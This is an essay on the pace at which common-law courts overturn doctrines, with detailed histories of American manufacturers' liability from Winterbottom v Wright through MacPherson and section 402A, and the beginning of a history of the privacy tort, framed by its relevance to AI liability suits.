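# How Courts Overturn Entrenched Doctrines, and What Their Pace Implies for AI Liability

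## How judge-made law changes

In England and countries that took their legal systems from it, such as the United States and Australia, judges have made much of the law on contracts, property and injuries by deciding one case after another. Lawyers call these judge-made rules the common law. In *Legal Reasoning*, Melvin Eisenberg counts the common law as one of the two systems that prevail in most developed economies. The other is civil law, in which judges must officially base every decision on a written code, as in France.

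A common-law rule can last for generations before courts abandon it. Sometimes a court announces the change in a single famous judgment, but by then earlier courts have usually made so many exceptions to the rule that few lawyers are surprised. The pace of this process now matters in practice to people who say an AI system injured them, because judges will first turn to rules that other judges made for guns, carriages and bottled drinks.

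### Torts, and which courts must follow which

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg has probably committed a tort. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. Judges developed many of its basic principles, and state legislatures and Congress have added statutes over time.

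Much judge-made law concerns negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, the plaintiff, must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that they suffered an injury of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. Proving causation ordinarily means showing that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is not too remote. A defendant is usually liable only for harms that a person could reasonably have anticipated.

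Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. The most prominent form is product liability, which lets a person hurt by a product recover from the business that sold it by proving that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. One reason courts give for this rule is that a company can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than a customer can. The defect may be an error in making one unit or a design defect, a flaw in the product's plan that affects every unit.

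A constitution overrides a statute, and a valid statute overrides judge-made law, as the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921). In the United States, Congress can also displace state tort law, wholly or in part, which lawyers call preemption. A legislature can therefore cut short any of the slow processes described below.

A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow. In the common law, they must follow it even if they think it wrong, so courts have much less freedom than private people to change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains this by distinguishing two kinds of authority. An expert's opinion is good evidence of what is true, but a precedent has a stronger force because the decision itself becomes part of the law. Cardozo gave a more practical reason for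 following precedent. His court had ten judges, of whom seven sat at a time, so without precedent the law in close cases could have changed from week to week depending on which judges were sitting.

A court must follow the decisions of higher courts in its own system, but not those of lower ones. A federal trial judge in the United States must follow the appeals court for that region, and the English Court of Appeal had to follow the House of Lords (whose judicial work passed to the UK Supreme Court in 2009). Most appeal courts must also follow their own past decisions, but can overrule them, that is, declare them no longer good law, in limited circumstances. One American state's highest court does not have to follow another's, so a new tort rule in New York does not change Ohio law unless an Ohio court or legislature adopts it.

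The only part of a judgment that binds later courts is the *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the disputed point of law that settled the case. Everything else, including the judge's illustrations and thoughts about other situations, is *obiter dicta*, remarks made in passing, which later courts are free to ignore. Cardozo was puzzled that judges, of all people, put faith in dicta, because when he reread his own opinions after a few months he found them full of holes.

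The ratio can be hard to find because the same ruling can be stated more or less broadly. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking from an opaque bottle of ginger beer with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. That ruling could equally be about drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure people if its maker is careless. The court's reasoning helps to fix the level of generality, but some judgments leave it open, and later judges can then decide how broadly the ruling applies.

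### How a rule wears away

The first tool is distinguishing, in which a court declines to apply a precedent because the facts in front of it differ in a way it treats as important. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court rules that someone who received trust property, in breach of the trust and without paying for it, must give it back. A later case involves another recipient who also paid nothing, but who relied on the gift, say by borrowing against it. The later court may let this recipient keep the property if its ruling keeps all the elements of the old one, adds something to them, and still yields the old result on the old facts. If A, B and C are the elements of the first ruling and D is the reliance, the first case held that A, B and C together mean "return it", and the second holds that A, B, C and D together mean "keep it".

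Any court can distinguish a precedent, even one it has no power to overrule. The English Court of Appeal could not overturn a House of Lords decision, but it could narrow one. Precedents therefore tend to erode first in lower courts, where judges have a hard case to decide and no other way around the precedent. But a court cannot distinguish a precedent by pointing to a fact that was present in the earlier case, because that would amount to calling the earlier decision wrong. Judges need new kinds of facts, and they get them only as fast as people have new kinds of accidents and disputes.

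Next the distinctions become recognised exceptions, and the exceptions grow. Cardozo's best example concerns contracts made for someone else's benefit. Traditionally, if A promised B to pay money to C, C could not sue A, and English courts still followed that rule in 1921. Courts in New York and most other American states had begun to allow such suits, at first only as an exception and with many restrictions. In Cardozo's account, the exceptions then broadened until little of the rule was left, without anyone having to abolish it. He described a similar change in the law of business competition. Fifty years earlier, with few exceptions, a man could conduct his business so as to injure a rival on purpose, but by 1921 most judges treated the old exceptions as the rule.

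The last step is open overruling, and it may come very late. Another old rule held that a spoken agreement could not change a contract under seal. By Cardozo's day, two printed initials had replaced the wax seal, and judges who claimed to follow the rule had made many exceptions to it. Cardozo attributed the rule's survival to timidity. A rule can evidently last long after exceptions have removed most of its force, so the number of exceptions is a poor guide to when a court will openly overrule it.

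In *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949), the law professor Edward Levi described these steps as a cycle. Courts create a rule and refine it until it breaks down and a new rule replaces it. He called case law a "moving classification system", in which rules sort cases into classes and each disputed case can shift the boundary a little.

*Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) illustrates the cycle with a series of claims for an invented welfare benefit, meant for people who are not expected to work. A small child's claim succeeds, so the rule is "pay if child". A forty-year-old's claim fails. In the refining stage, a seventeen-year-old claims and the deciders have to define "child". They choose anyone below the age of majority. Then a ninety-year-old claims, and because refusing would be absurd, the deciders add a separate rule for the elderly. They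 make an exception for a twenty-year-old student, but not for a thirty-five-year-old who is studying after years of working. Somebody then proposes replacing this patchwork with a simpler rule, which is to pay anyone who is outside working age or still in continuous education. Every earlier claimant keeps the same result, but the reason for it has changed. Soon a prisoner claims, followed by an eighty-year-old man who has spent some seventy-five years abroad, and the exceptions start to accumulate again.

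Lawyers' arguments change as a doctrine changes. Early on, they argue about who belongs in the class. In the middle, they warn of floodgates, the danger that a ruling will let in too many claims. At the end, they argue that several scattered rules are really one. Levi did not explain how a judge chooses between the old rule and its rival. Henderson and Bench-Capon propose that the judge prefer whichever accounts for more of the precedents, with changes in society breaking a tie. That seems a fair description of what judges write in their opinions, but it does not predict when they will adopt the rival rule. Doctrine can also change back. In the American cases on searching luggage in cars without a warrant, courts appear to have allowed the evidence, then excluded it, then allowed it again, while insisting that the decisions were consistent.

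Cardozo thought that all this left judges a real but small share in making law. A judge, he wrote, "legislates only between gaps", filling spaces that statutes and precedents have left open. He saw the law changing inch by inch, with effects measured in decades and even centuries. The remark about gaps understates the role he gave judges. In the same lectures he listed rules that courts had turned into their opposites, and he argued that judges should hesitate less to openly abandon a rule that experience had shown to be unjust or harmful, especially if the parties had not relied on it and the conditions that produced it had passed. American courts were more willing to do this than English ones, since the House of Lords held itself absolutely bound by its own decisions until 1966.

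### What holds courts back

Unlike a legislature, a court cannot take up a problem until someone sues, and even then the parties generally choose the questions it decides. In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), an immigration consultant appealed against her convictions. The appeals court invited three outside organisations to argue a broader question that she had never raised, then struck down the statute on that basis. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, quoting an earlier judge, wrote that courts do not "sally forth each day looking for wrongs to right". She called the principle supple, and judges do sometimes ask for argument on an extra point. Even so, a doubtful rule can last simply because nobody with the money and the right facts has challenged it.

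When a suitable case does arrive, the court decides only that case. Levi, discussing how judges read statutes, wrote that courts are "normally timid" and, because they settle one dispute at a time, can hardly compel a controversial reform unless they stand by an unpopular doctrine for years. He thought legislators should make controversial changes because voters can hold them responsible. Yet he admitted that in many controversies nobody could expect a legislature to act, and that the courts often looked like the only hope.

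When a court overrules a precedent, the new rule normally applies to past conduct as well as future conduct, so a defendant can lose under a rule that did not exist when it acted. Cardozo defended this by citing *MacPherson v. Buick*, his 1916 decision about a car with a defective wheel. He argued that no manufacturer skips an inspection because it believes it owes a duty only to the buyer. That may well be true of wheel inspections, but the defence is weaker for a company that set its prices and bought its insurance in reliance on the old rule. Judges who worry about such reliance have a reason to leave the old rule in place. Courts do decline to apply a new rule to past conduct when the hardship would be intolerable. Cardozo's example was a statute that the highest court declares void and later declares valid, and most courts protected people who had acted on the first decision.

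Finally, most lawsuits don't change the law. The parties often agree on the rule and fight about who did what, and a decision on the facts sets no precedent. A settlement sets none either, because no court has ruled on the disputed point. A company that faces many similar claims can therefore settle with the plaintiff whose case is most likely to produce a rule that hurts it, and go to judgment against plaintiffs with weaker cases. Even a plaintiff who wins at trial changes the law very little, because a trial court has no lower courts to bind and the case must be decided on appeal to set a binding precedent.

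### Three intervals and two kinds of change

Someone who asks how long courts take to change a rule could have any of three stretches of time in mind.

The *lifetime* of the old rule runs from the decision that established it to the leading decision, in which a court with authority first openly replaces the rule. The *challenge period* starts much later, at the first serious challenge, and also ends at the leading decision. A serious challenge can be a lawsuit, a dissenting opinion or a published argument, but it must attack the rule itself, and lawyers and judges must then take it up. *Diffusion* begins at the leading decision and lasts until most comparable jurisdictions have adopted the new rule.

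In a hypothetical case, a court lays down a rule in 1850, a plaintiff first asks a court to discard it in 1900, a leading decision does so in 1920, and most other states have followed by 1950. The rule's lifetime is seventy years, the challenge period is twenty, and diffusion takes thirty. A critic of the courts will quote the seventy years, though nobody had asked a court to change the rule for the first fifty. A defender will quote the twenty years, but that figure leaves out the delay in other states, where a person injured in 1940 could still face the old rule forty years after the first challenge. Adding the lifetime to the challenge period would be worse than using either figure, since it counts the same twenty years twice. The date of the first serious challenge is also partly a matter of judgment, and historians can reasonably differ over it by some years.

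The sort of change the plaintiff needs also matters. A court can extend an existing rule by applying it to new facts, or reverse the rule by discarding it. A court that already makes car manufacturers pay for defective wheels extends its rule when it makes an aircraft manufacturer pay for a defective wing. It would be reversing a rule if it had always required proof of carelessness and then stopped requiring it. A workable test for extension is whether the court can find for the plaintiff without calling any binding decision wrong. The boundary blurs, however, because many small extensions of an exception can end a rule without any judge reversing it, as the contract cases show.

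The three intervals measure reversals, which only a court with the power to overrule can make. Any trial judge can extend a rule, so a plaintiff who needs only an extension should expect a shorter wait, perhaps no longer than one lawsuit and its appeals.

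## Manufacturers' liability: from Winterbottom v Wright to strict liability

American courts changed the law on defective products twice. They first abandoned privity, the rule that an injured person could sue a manufacturer only if the two had a direct contract. New York's highest court did this in 1916, and Mississippi's did fifty years later. Courts then stopped requiring proof that the manufacturer had been careless, and most states made that change within a decade.

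### A mail coach and a jar of poison

Lawyers usually trace the privity rule to *Winterbottom v Wright*, an 1842 English decision. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach. The coach collapsed and injured its driver, Winterbottom, who sued Wright and lost because he was not a party to that contract. The judges reasoned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, and Lord Abinger warned of "the most absurd and outrageous consequences".

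This was a weak basis for a rule about manufacturers. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) quotes two later critics. A student in the Harvard Law Review argued in 1918 that the outcome depended on how Winterbottom's lawyers had framed his claim. Forty years later, a Michigan judge complained that American courts had made a general rule out of a casual remark in a case that did not even involve a manufacturer.

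New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, soon considered the rule. In 1849 Mary Anne Thomas took what her druggist had sold as extract of dandelion. She had convulsions within hours and was in pain for weeks. The jar contained belladonna, a poison, which Hosea Winchester's business had packed under the wrong label. Winchester argued that he had no contract with her, but in *Thomas v Winchester* (1852) the court held him liable. The judges reasoned that a falsely labeled poison put life in imminent danger and could only be expected to harm whoever took it.

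The court left *Winterbottom* in place. Chief Judge Ruggles still assumed that the seller of a defective carriage owed nothing to a stranger hurt in it. He distinguished the carriage from the poison, and New York lawyers argued for the next sixty years about which other products were more like the poison.

### What counted as imminent danger

At first the court refused to go further. In *Loop v Litchfield* (1870), the makers of an iron balance wheel for a circular saw had found a flaw in it, plugged the hole with lead and sold the wheel cheaply to a buyer who knew about the repair. Some five years later it burst and killed a neighbour who had leased the saw. The court found for the makers, reasoning that an iron wheel was not dangerous in the way poison or gunpowder was. It followed that decision in *Losee v Clute* (1873), where a paper mill's steam boiler had blown up and damaged a neighbour's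 property.

In *Devlin v Smith* (1882) the court extended the exception. A builder had put up a high scaffold for a painting contractor, and it gave way under one of the contractor's men. The court held that the builder owed the workman a duty of care even though they had no contract. A properly built scaffold is safe, so the exception now covered at least one thing that was dangerous only because of bad work. In 1909 the court allowed a similar claim over a restaurant's exploding coffee urn. It had not overruled *Loop* or *Losee*, so a lawyer could find authority in New York for either side.

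Courts elsewhere were no more consistent, as two cases involving threshing machines show. *The Tort Revolution* (Drake, 2010) begins with an accident on a Missouri farm in 1888, when the cylinder of a new thresher flew apart and killed a man named Heizer, who was helping the owner. The state's supreme court ruled in 1892 that the maker owed Heizer nothing, because he had not bought the machine and because a thresher, like a handsaw, was not comparable to a poison. In *Huset v J.I. Case* (1903), a worker in a similar position had a leg amputated above the knee after a thresher's cover bent under him and let the leg into the moving teeth. A federal appeals court let him sue because he alleged that the company had known of the danger and concealed it.

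The *Huset* judges insisted that privity was the established rule throughout the English-speaking world, but they then listed three exceptions that together left it little scope. The first covered products meant to preserve, destroy or affect human life. The second covered defective equipment that an owner invited people to use, and the third covered anything the seller knew to be imminently dangerous and sold without a warning.

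The privity rule may never have protected American manufacturers much. Lahav (2023), in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, argues that American courts generally held manufacturers to a duty of care from the 1850s on, and that defendants who raised a privity defence mostly failed. Up to 1916, 110 state decisions mention *Winterbottom*, many of them about services such as telegrams and title searches. Only 25 concern products, even when livestock and faulty buildings are counted as products. By Lahav's classification, courts rejected the privity defence in 14 of these and accepted it in 11.

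A split of fourteen to eleven does not look like a settled rule in either direction. Lahav's case is much stronger for mass-produced consumer goods, such as medicine and soap, because every court in the sample that considered *Winterbottom* in those cases declined to apply it. The privity defence was most successful in suits by injured workers, but even there it failed in seven of thirteen cases. The sample omits the Missouri thresher case and decisions that applied privity without naming *Winterbottom*. Still, the count makes the older picture of a general immunity with a few odd exceptions hard to believe. For someone hurt by tinned meat, the change in 1916 was closer to an extension of existing law than a reversal.

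### MacPherson v Buick

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wooden wheel collapsed while he was driving. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not tested it. Buick treated the suit as a threat to its whole business, sending a lawyer from Detroit to the trial in Saratoga Springs and calling experts from leading car and wheel makers.

Another driver, Johnson, had just lost on nearly identical facts. His Cadillac had turned over when a wheel made of rotten wood broke at 12 to 15 miles an hour. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 1915 that Cadillac owed him nothing because a car was not inherently dangerous. Judge Coxe dissented, writing that rules made for stagecoaches and farm implements "become archaic" when applied to a machine that could do 50 miles an hour. He added that if the law gave Johnson no remedy, it was time to change it.

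Cardozo, writing for the New York Court of Appeals in 1916, reached the result Coxe wanted but said nothing about changing the law. He began with *Thomas v Winchester* and described the later decisions as steadily broadening its principle. Buick argued that the exception covered only things whose normal function was to injure or destroy. Cardozo answered that the scaffold and coffee urn cases had already gone beyond that, and that if they had extended the rule, "this court is committed to the extension."

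Cardozo explained the awkward precedents by their facts. In *Loop* the buyer had known about the flaw and accepted the risk, and the wheel had lasted five years, so the danger could hardly have been imminent. In *Losee* the buyer had also tested the boiler, and the maker knew that its own test would not be the last. MacPherson had done no testing, and Buick had no reason to expect that he would. Courts ordinarily distinguish precedents this way, but Cardozo did so to make room for a much broader rule than the one he had inherited.

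Under the new rule, a manufacturer has a duty to make a product carefully if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when made carelessly, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. The duty applies whether or not the manufacturer has a contract with the person who gets hurt. Cardozo limited the rule to probable dangers, not merely possible ones, and left open whether the makers of component parts were liable too. He wrote that the court had put the source of the duty "where it ought to be", in the law rather than in contract.

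Chief Judge Bartlett, the only dissenter, thought the decision changed the law. He could not see how to uphold the verdict without overruling what the court had often said about carriages. He argued that at eight miles an hour, the speed MacPherson was said to have been going, a bad wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage.

Scholars still disagree about who was right. William Prosser, the leading American writer on torts in the mid-twentieth century, described Cardozo as wielding "a mighty axe" and burying the rule under its exception. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Myths of MacPherson* (2016), deny that the opinion was an exercise in policy-making or an early form of strict liability. They think Cardozo gave the most convincing reading of existing New York law. Lahav largely agrees, but thinks Cardozo conceded too much by granting that privity had ever been the main rule.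 Bartlett, however, was right about carriages, on which the earlier judges had been explicit. Cardozo fairly described where the decisions had been heading, but his reading conflicted with parts of them.

### How fast other courts followed

Johnson was the first to benefit. At his second trial, the judge found Cadillac negligent and put the damages at $10,000, but dismissed the claim because of the 1915 ruling. In 1919 the federal appeals court abandoned that ruling by two votes to one and found for Johnson. Federal courts did not then have to follow state judges on common law, but the majority gave *MacPherson* great weight.

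New York's own courts were slower. Van Detta studied how the state's intermediate appeal courts applied *MacPherson* over the next thirty years and found that judges repeatedly read it narrowly, partly, in his view, because Cardozo had hidden how much he was changing. Lower courts are more likely to apply an opinion narrowly if it is written as a modest application of old cases. Federal judges in the state also had trouble with it. In 1942 one cited *MacPherson* as authority for dismissing a claim because there was no contract between the parties, and in 1954 an appeals court was still asking whether a baby's folding bath was "inherently dangerous".

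In 1950 New York's highest court ruled in *Campo v Scofield* that a manufacturer need not guard against a danger that users could plainly see, and it left any change to the legislature. The court did not abandon that rule until 1976.

Massachusetts kept the privity rule for thirty years after *MacPherson*, then rejected it in a single case, *Carter v Yardley* (1946). Perfume bought from a Boston shop had burned a woman's face. The state's highest court said that *MacPherson* had made the exception swallow the rule, that the rule was unsound in principle, and that most other states had dropped it. The court was more direct than Cardozo had been, writing, "We now abandon it in this Commonwealth."

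Mississippi held out longest of the states that Van Detta examines. In 1928 its supreme court threw out a jury's award for the death of a man whose Ford truck went into a ditch when a defective part broke. The judges said that a car was not dangerous in itself and that Mississippi precedent required privity. The question then hardly came before the court for a quarter of a century. In 1954 and 1962, the court decided such cases on other grounds and left the privity rule in place.

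Federal courts dropped privity in Mississippi cases before the state's own court did. A worker hurt by an emery wheel in Mississippi had sued the maker in Rhode Island, and in 1957 the federal appeals court in Boston decided the case under Mississippi law. It let the worker sue because it predicted that Mississippi would drop privity as soon as it got a suitable case. The federal appeals court for Mississippi's own region adopted the same view in 1962, so for a few years a person injured in the state could do better by suing in federal court. In 1966, in *State Stove v Hodges*, the Mississippi court gave up privity and adopted strict liability in the same decision, moving the state almost directly from the oldest rule to the newest.

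Accounts of this spread disagree. By 1946 the Massachusetts judges regarded *MacPherson* as generally accepted, and a law professor surveying the field in 1962 found only a few states still coming round to it. Van Detta shows that courts could accept it in name yet remain reluctant to apply it for decades. Lahav's evidence suggests that many places had less to change than the dates of adoption imply. Massachusetts courts had allowed a suit over mislabelled medicine in 1870 and one over bad food in 1885, long before the state's judges openly gave up the old rule in 1946. Dating the spread by each state's leading decision will therefore overstate the delay for food and medicine, though it is probably more accurate for machinery.

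Britain followed in 1932 with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, in which May Donoghue said she had found a snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a Scottish café. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the consumer if it sells a product that nobody can inspect before use. Lord Atkin's method resembled Cardozo's. He left *Winterbottom* standing as a decision about contracts, and he wrote that Cardozo had stated the principles as he himself would wish to. Australian judges took up both opinions, and one wrote to Atkin of the "profound satisfaction" at how closely they agreed. Courts in the civil-law countries had less doctrine to overturn. According to two scholars whom Van Detta cites, French law had by 1896 reached the position that American law reached in 1916.

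### From fault to strict liability

*MacPherson* let injured people sue, but they still had to prove negligence, and the evidence was usually inside the factory or destroyed in the accident. In *Escola v Coca-Cola* (1944), a California waitress sued after a bottle exploded in her hand. She could not show what the bottling company had done wrong, but the court upheld her award because the jury could infer negligence from the explosion.

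Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but rejected the reasoning. He argued that if juries could infer negligence no matter what precautions the company proved, the courts were already close to strict liability and should say so. He thought a manufacturer should be liable for its defective products because it was best placed to prevent the defects, and because it could insure against the injuries and spread the cost over all its customers. No other judge joined him, and for sixteen years no court adopted the idea.

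The next step came in New Jersey, through contract law. Ten days after Claus Henningsen bought a new Chrysler, according to Quimbee's case summary *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*, the steering wheel spun in his wife Helen's hands and the car crashed. The car was too badly damaged to tell whether the steering had been defective, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim for lack of evidence. That left a claim for breach of warranty, the promise the law implies in a sale that the goods are fit for use. A seller can break that promise without being careless. But only a buyer could enforce it, and the contract limited the buyer to replacement parts.

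In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court set aside both restrictions. It held that the implied warranty also protected Helen Henningsen, who was not the buyer, and that the clause limiting that warranty was void for personal injury claims. Justice Francis called such clauses a "studied effort to frustrate" the protections the law had given buyers.

Victor Goldberg, a law professor, found that carmakers had not spent decades using the small print to escape *MacPherson*, although the opinion leaves that impression. A survey of appeal decisions published in 1960 showed that the companies' lawyers had hardly ever relied on the disclaimer in injury suits, even though it might have won the case outright. John Goldberg calls this a puzzle in his 2017 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors write about each other's work.

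Victor Goldberg argues that manufacturers did not need the disclaimer. Most plaintiffs could not sue on a warranty, and those who could had to give notice in time. Plaintiffs who alleged negligence had to prove it, and any carelessness of their own was a complete defence. John Goldberg finds this largely convincing but asks why the manufacturers' lawyers did not want to win even more often. He suspects they were afraid of provoking the courts. The disclaimer bound only the buyer, as Chrysler admitted in its brief, so a company relying on it would have had to argue that it owed a duty of care to a passenger but not to its own customer. Reported appeals suggest that by 1960 the requirement to prove fault was a much bigger obstacle to recovery than the disclaimer, but they cannot settle the matter because they leave out everyone who read the disclaimer and never sued.

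Three years after *Henningsen*, Traynor had a majority. In *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), a man was using a home power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The manufacturer objected that he had given notice of his warranty claim too late. Traynor, writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that notice did not matter because the liability was not contractual. A manufacturer was strictly liable in tort if it put a product on the market knowing that people would use it without inspecting it, and a defect injured someone. *MacPherson* had included the condition about inspection, but it had also required carelessness, which Traynor left out.

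### Section 402A

Two state courts had now adopted strict liability by different routes. The doctrine then spread across the country through a Restatement published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Restatements set out the common law in numbered sections with explanatory comments. They look like legal codes, but their rules have no legal force until a court adopts them.

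Prosser led the drafting of the second Restatement of Torts. His 1961 draft proposed strict liability for food, and his 1962 draft added products for intimate bodily use. In 1964 the American Law Institute approved section 402A, which covered "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, and published it in 1965. Under section 402A, the seller was liable even if it had taken all possible care and had no contract with the injured person.

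A Restatement is supposed to report what courts are doing, and Prosser cited forty decisions as evidence of a trend. Twenty years later George Priest, a law professor at Yale, read them and found that three clearly endorsed strict liability for products and five more possibly did (Pushaw 2025, *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*). In the other thirty-two, courts had only relaxed the privity requirement, using negligence or warranty. So Prosser was describing a rule he expected courts to adopt, and his description helped bring that about. Fourteen states had adopted strict liability within three years, and forty-one within ten.

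This went faster than the spread of *MacPherson* because judges no longer had to work out how far another state's opinion reached. The rule came in two short paragraphs that a lawyer could copy into a complaint. The Institute was also a conservative body, which made the rule respectable. And the change was small in the cases the drafters mostly had in mind, because courts had already been bending the rules on negligence and warranty so that people injured by a badly made product usually won.

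Including a rule in a Restatement does not guarantee that courts will adopt it quickly, however. The first Restatement of Torts included the *MacPherson* rule in 1934, but Massachusetts accepted it only in 1946 and Mississippi only in 1966.

Courts made the larger change afterwards, through interpretation. Priest argued in a second article, in 1989, that the drafters had only manufacturing defects in mind, such as a cracked bottle. Fifty-one of the fifty-four examples in the official comments involve such defects. From the late 1960s courts also applied the section to faulty designs, and in the 1970s to inadequate warnings. People suing over chatbots now rely chiefly on these two kinds of claim.

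Michael Green, another law professor, replies that the drafters cared about how dangerous a product was rather than where the danger came from, and that earlier cases had simply tended to involve manufacturing defects. Pushaw agrees with Priest but admits that nobody can settle the point, because the drafters don't seem to have thought much about different kinds of defect.

Courts found defective designs harder to judge than manufacturing defects such as cracked bottles. They could compare a broken bottle with a sound one, but when every unit has the same design, there is nothing to compare it with. Some courts asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weighed its risks against its usefulness, which is much like asking whether the designer had been careless. The American Law Institute's third Restatement, in 1998, largely returned design and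 warning claims to that sort of inquiry, so for these claims the second reversal, to strict liability, went less far than its name suggests.

### Why the courts changed their minds

Judges themselves tended to attribute the change to new technology. Coxe and Cardozo both wrote that the law of the stagecoach did not suit the motor car. The economically minded scholars William Landes and Richard Posner offer a broader version of this explanation, in which strict liability was an efficient response to cities, factories and products too complicated for a buyer to judge.

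Technology partly explains these reversals, but not their dates. Both concerned goods that reached strangers through dealers, and courts had allowed claims early on for medicines and tinned food because the buyer could not see inside. But threshers were much the same in 1892 and 1903. Mississippi had the same Fords as New York and kept privity for fifty years longer. As Pushaw points out, cities and factories had been growing steadily since the late nineteenth century, so their growth is a poor explanation for a change that most states made between 1964 and 1974.

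Priest's explanation, published in 1985, is that professors changed their minds first. From about 1930 a few of them developed what they called enterprise liability, the view that a business should pay for the injuries its products cause. Fleming James argued for spreading losses, as Traynor did in *Escola*. Friedrich Kessler attacked the idea that a consumer freely agreed to a standard contract drafted by a large corporation, and *Henningsen* relied heavily on his work. Prosser combined these arguments into a rule that courts could use. By the late 1950s most academic lawyers agreed, and the courts then moved quickly.

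Drake similarly describes a revolution from the top, carried out by judges and professors, with nothing like the planned series of lawsuits that the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, brought against segregation. He explains the delay by the time it took for law students of the 1920s, who had learned to think of law as an instrument of social policy, to become judges. They were on the bench by the 1950s and 1960s.

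Priest's critics say he left out most of American history. Gary Schwartz traced strict liability to a slow shift in public feeling that began with the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, and continued with post-war distrust of big business. On this view, judges kept adjusting negligence law in the consumer's favour until they arrived at strict liability. In the 1940s, Levi had told a similar story about the widening list of "dangerous" products.

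Pushaw, for whom Priest was a friend and mentor, concedes that this is sound up to 1964 but disputes it for the years after. He argues that if sympathy for consumers had been enough, courts would have adopted strict liability in 1938 or 1952, and that the change was not gradual once section 402A existed. This is a good argument about timing, but he is less persuasive when he asks why the liberal mood of the 1960s did not also lead judges to adopt Critical Legal Studies. That school of legal theory took shape only in the 1970s and offered no rule that an injured person could plead.

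The same objection about timing applies to the professors. James was writing in the 1930s and Traynor gave the full argument in 1944, so the ideas were available long before courts used them. Pushaw answers that the consensus formed only in the late 1950s. But a consensus among professors has no effect until judges share it and have a case to apply it to. Other critics think Priest overstated the influence of James and Kessler. Pushaw defends Priest's emphasis on them but adds that Traynor had the greatest practical influence on the courts.

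Priest also thought that enterprise liability, taken to its logical end, would make manufacturers pay for every injury their products cause. Courts have refused to go that far. Gregory Keating replies that the theory makes a business responsible only for the risks characteristic of its own activity.

Lawyers had their own reasons to press for change. Paul Rubin and Martin Bailey argue that plaintiffs' lawyers were the main force behind it. They formed a national association in 1946, added a group for product cases in 1950, and in the 1960s ran an exchange where members shared expert witnesses and tactics. Kyle Graham adds that *Escola* was only the most famous of a great many bottle cases from the 1940s to the 1960s, each showing how hard it was to prove fault. Pushaw treats the lawyers' role as a complement to Priest's account, since they took their arguments from the professors. That seems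 right about the arguments, but it understates the lawyers' effect on the pace, because courts could revisit the privity rule only when a case raised it. Mississippi's highest court went almost twenty-five years without such a case.

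## Privacy: from an 1890 article to a right to sue

People who found their face on an advertisement, or their private life in a newspaper, faced a gap in the law rather than an old rule like the one that people injured by products had to get past. No court had ever said that a person could sue over privacy as such. Georgia's highest court said so in 1905, and judges or legislators in nearly every other American state followed over the next century. English judges developed similar protection while denying that they had created a general privacy tort. Australia's highest court hesitated for so long that Parliament created a right to sue instead.

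### The camera and the gossip column

For most of the nineteenth century, photographers needed their subjects to cooperate by sitting still. By 1890, faster cameras had removed that need. In June of that year, an actress named Manola went to court in New York because someone in a box at the Broadway Theatre had photographed her by flashlight in the costume her part required. The court barred any use of the picture, but the defendant never appeared, so nobody argued the law.

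Six months later two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, did argue it. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), they complained that newspapers had turned gossip into a trade and that "instantaneous photographs" had invaded domestic life. They wanted to show that judges could provide a remedy under existing law, without waiting for a legislature.

Defamation, the law of libel and slander, did not protect privacy. It protects reputation, so a true and harmless account of a private dinner gave the host no claim, and the common law allowed no damages for hurt feelings alone.

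The cases on private papers looked more promising. Courts had long stopped people from publishing other people's letters and manuscripts, usually on the ground that these were property. Warren and Brandeis thought property could not explain some simple examples. If a man's diary mentions that he and his wife ate apart one evening, nobody may publish the entry or even the fact, though the fact is hardly a literary work. In *Prince Albert v Strange* (1849), English judges stopped a man from publishing a catalogue that described etchings the prince and Queen Victoria had made for their own pleasure, though copyright would not have prevented a mere description. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the real principle was "inviolate personality", and that it ought to cover a person's face, sayings and family life as well as their papers.

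In other cases judges had relied on a contract or a duty of confidence. In 1888 an English court stopped a photographer from selling Christmas cards that bore a customer's portrait, because he had implicitly agreed to use the negative only for her copies. When the judge asked whether a man who had taken the picture "on the sly" could exhibit it, the customer's own lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to enforce. Warren and Brandeis built on that exchange, arguing that contract law had been adequate while a portrait required a sitting, but that only tort law could protect people once strangers could photograph them unnoticed.

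Warren and Brandeis proposed a limited right to privacy. It would not cover matters of public interest, reports of court or legislative proceedings, most spoken gossip, or anything the person had already published. But neither the truth of the story nor the publisher's lack of malice would be a defence. The usual remedy would be damages, and they conceded that criminal penalties would need legislation.

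The weakness in Warren and Brandeis's argument, which they admitted, was that every judge they cited had given some narrower reason for the decision. *Prosser's Privacy Law* (Richards and Solove, 2010) describes the article as a creative reading of the precedents and as part of an effort by the elites of the time to protect their reputations from the masses. Prosser, who led the drafting of section 402A, believed that press coverage of the wedding of Warren's daughter had provoked the article, but later historians have shown that it could not have.

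### An advertisement for flour and one for life insurance

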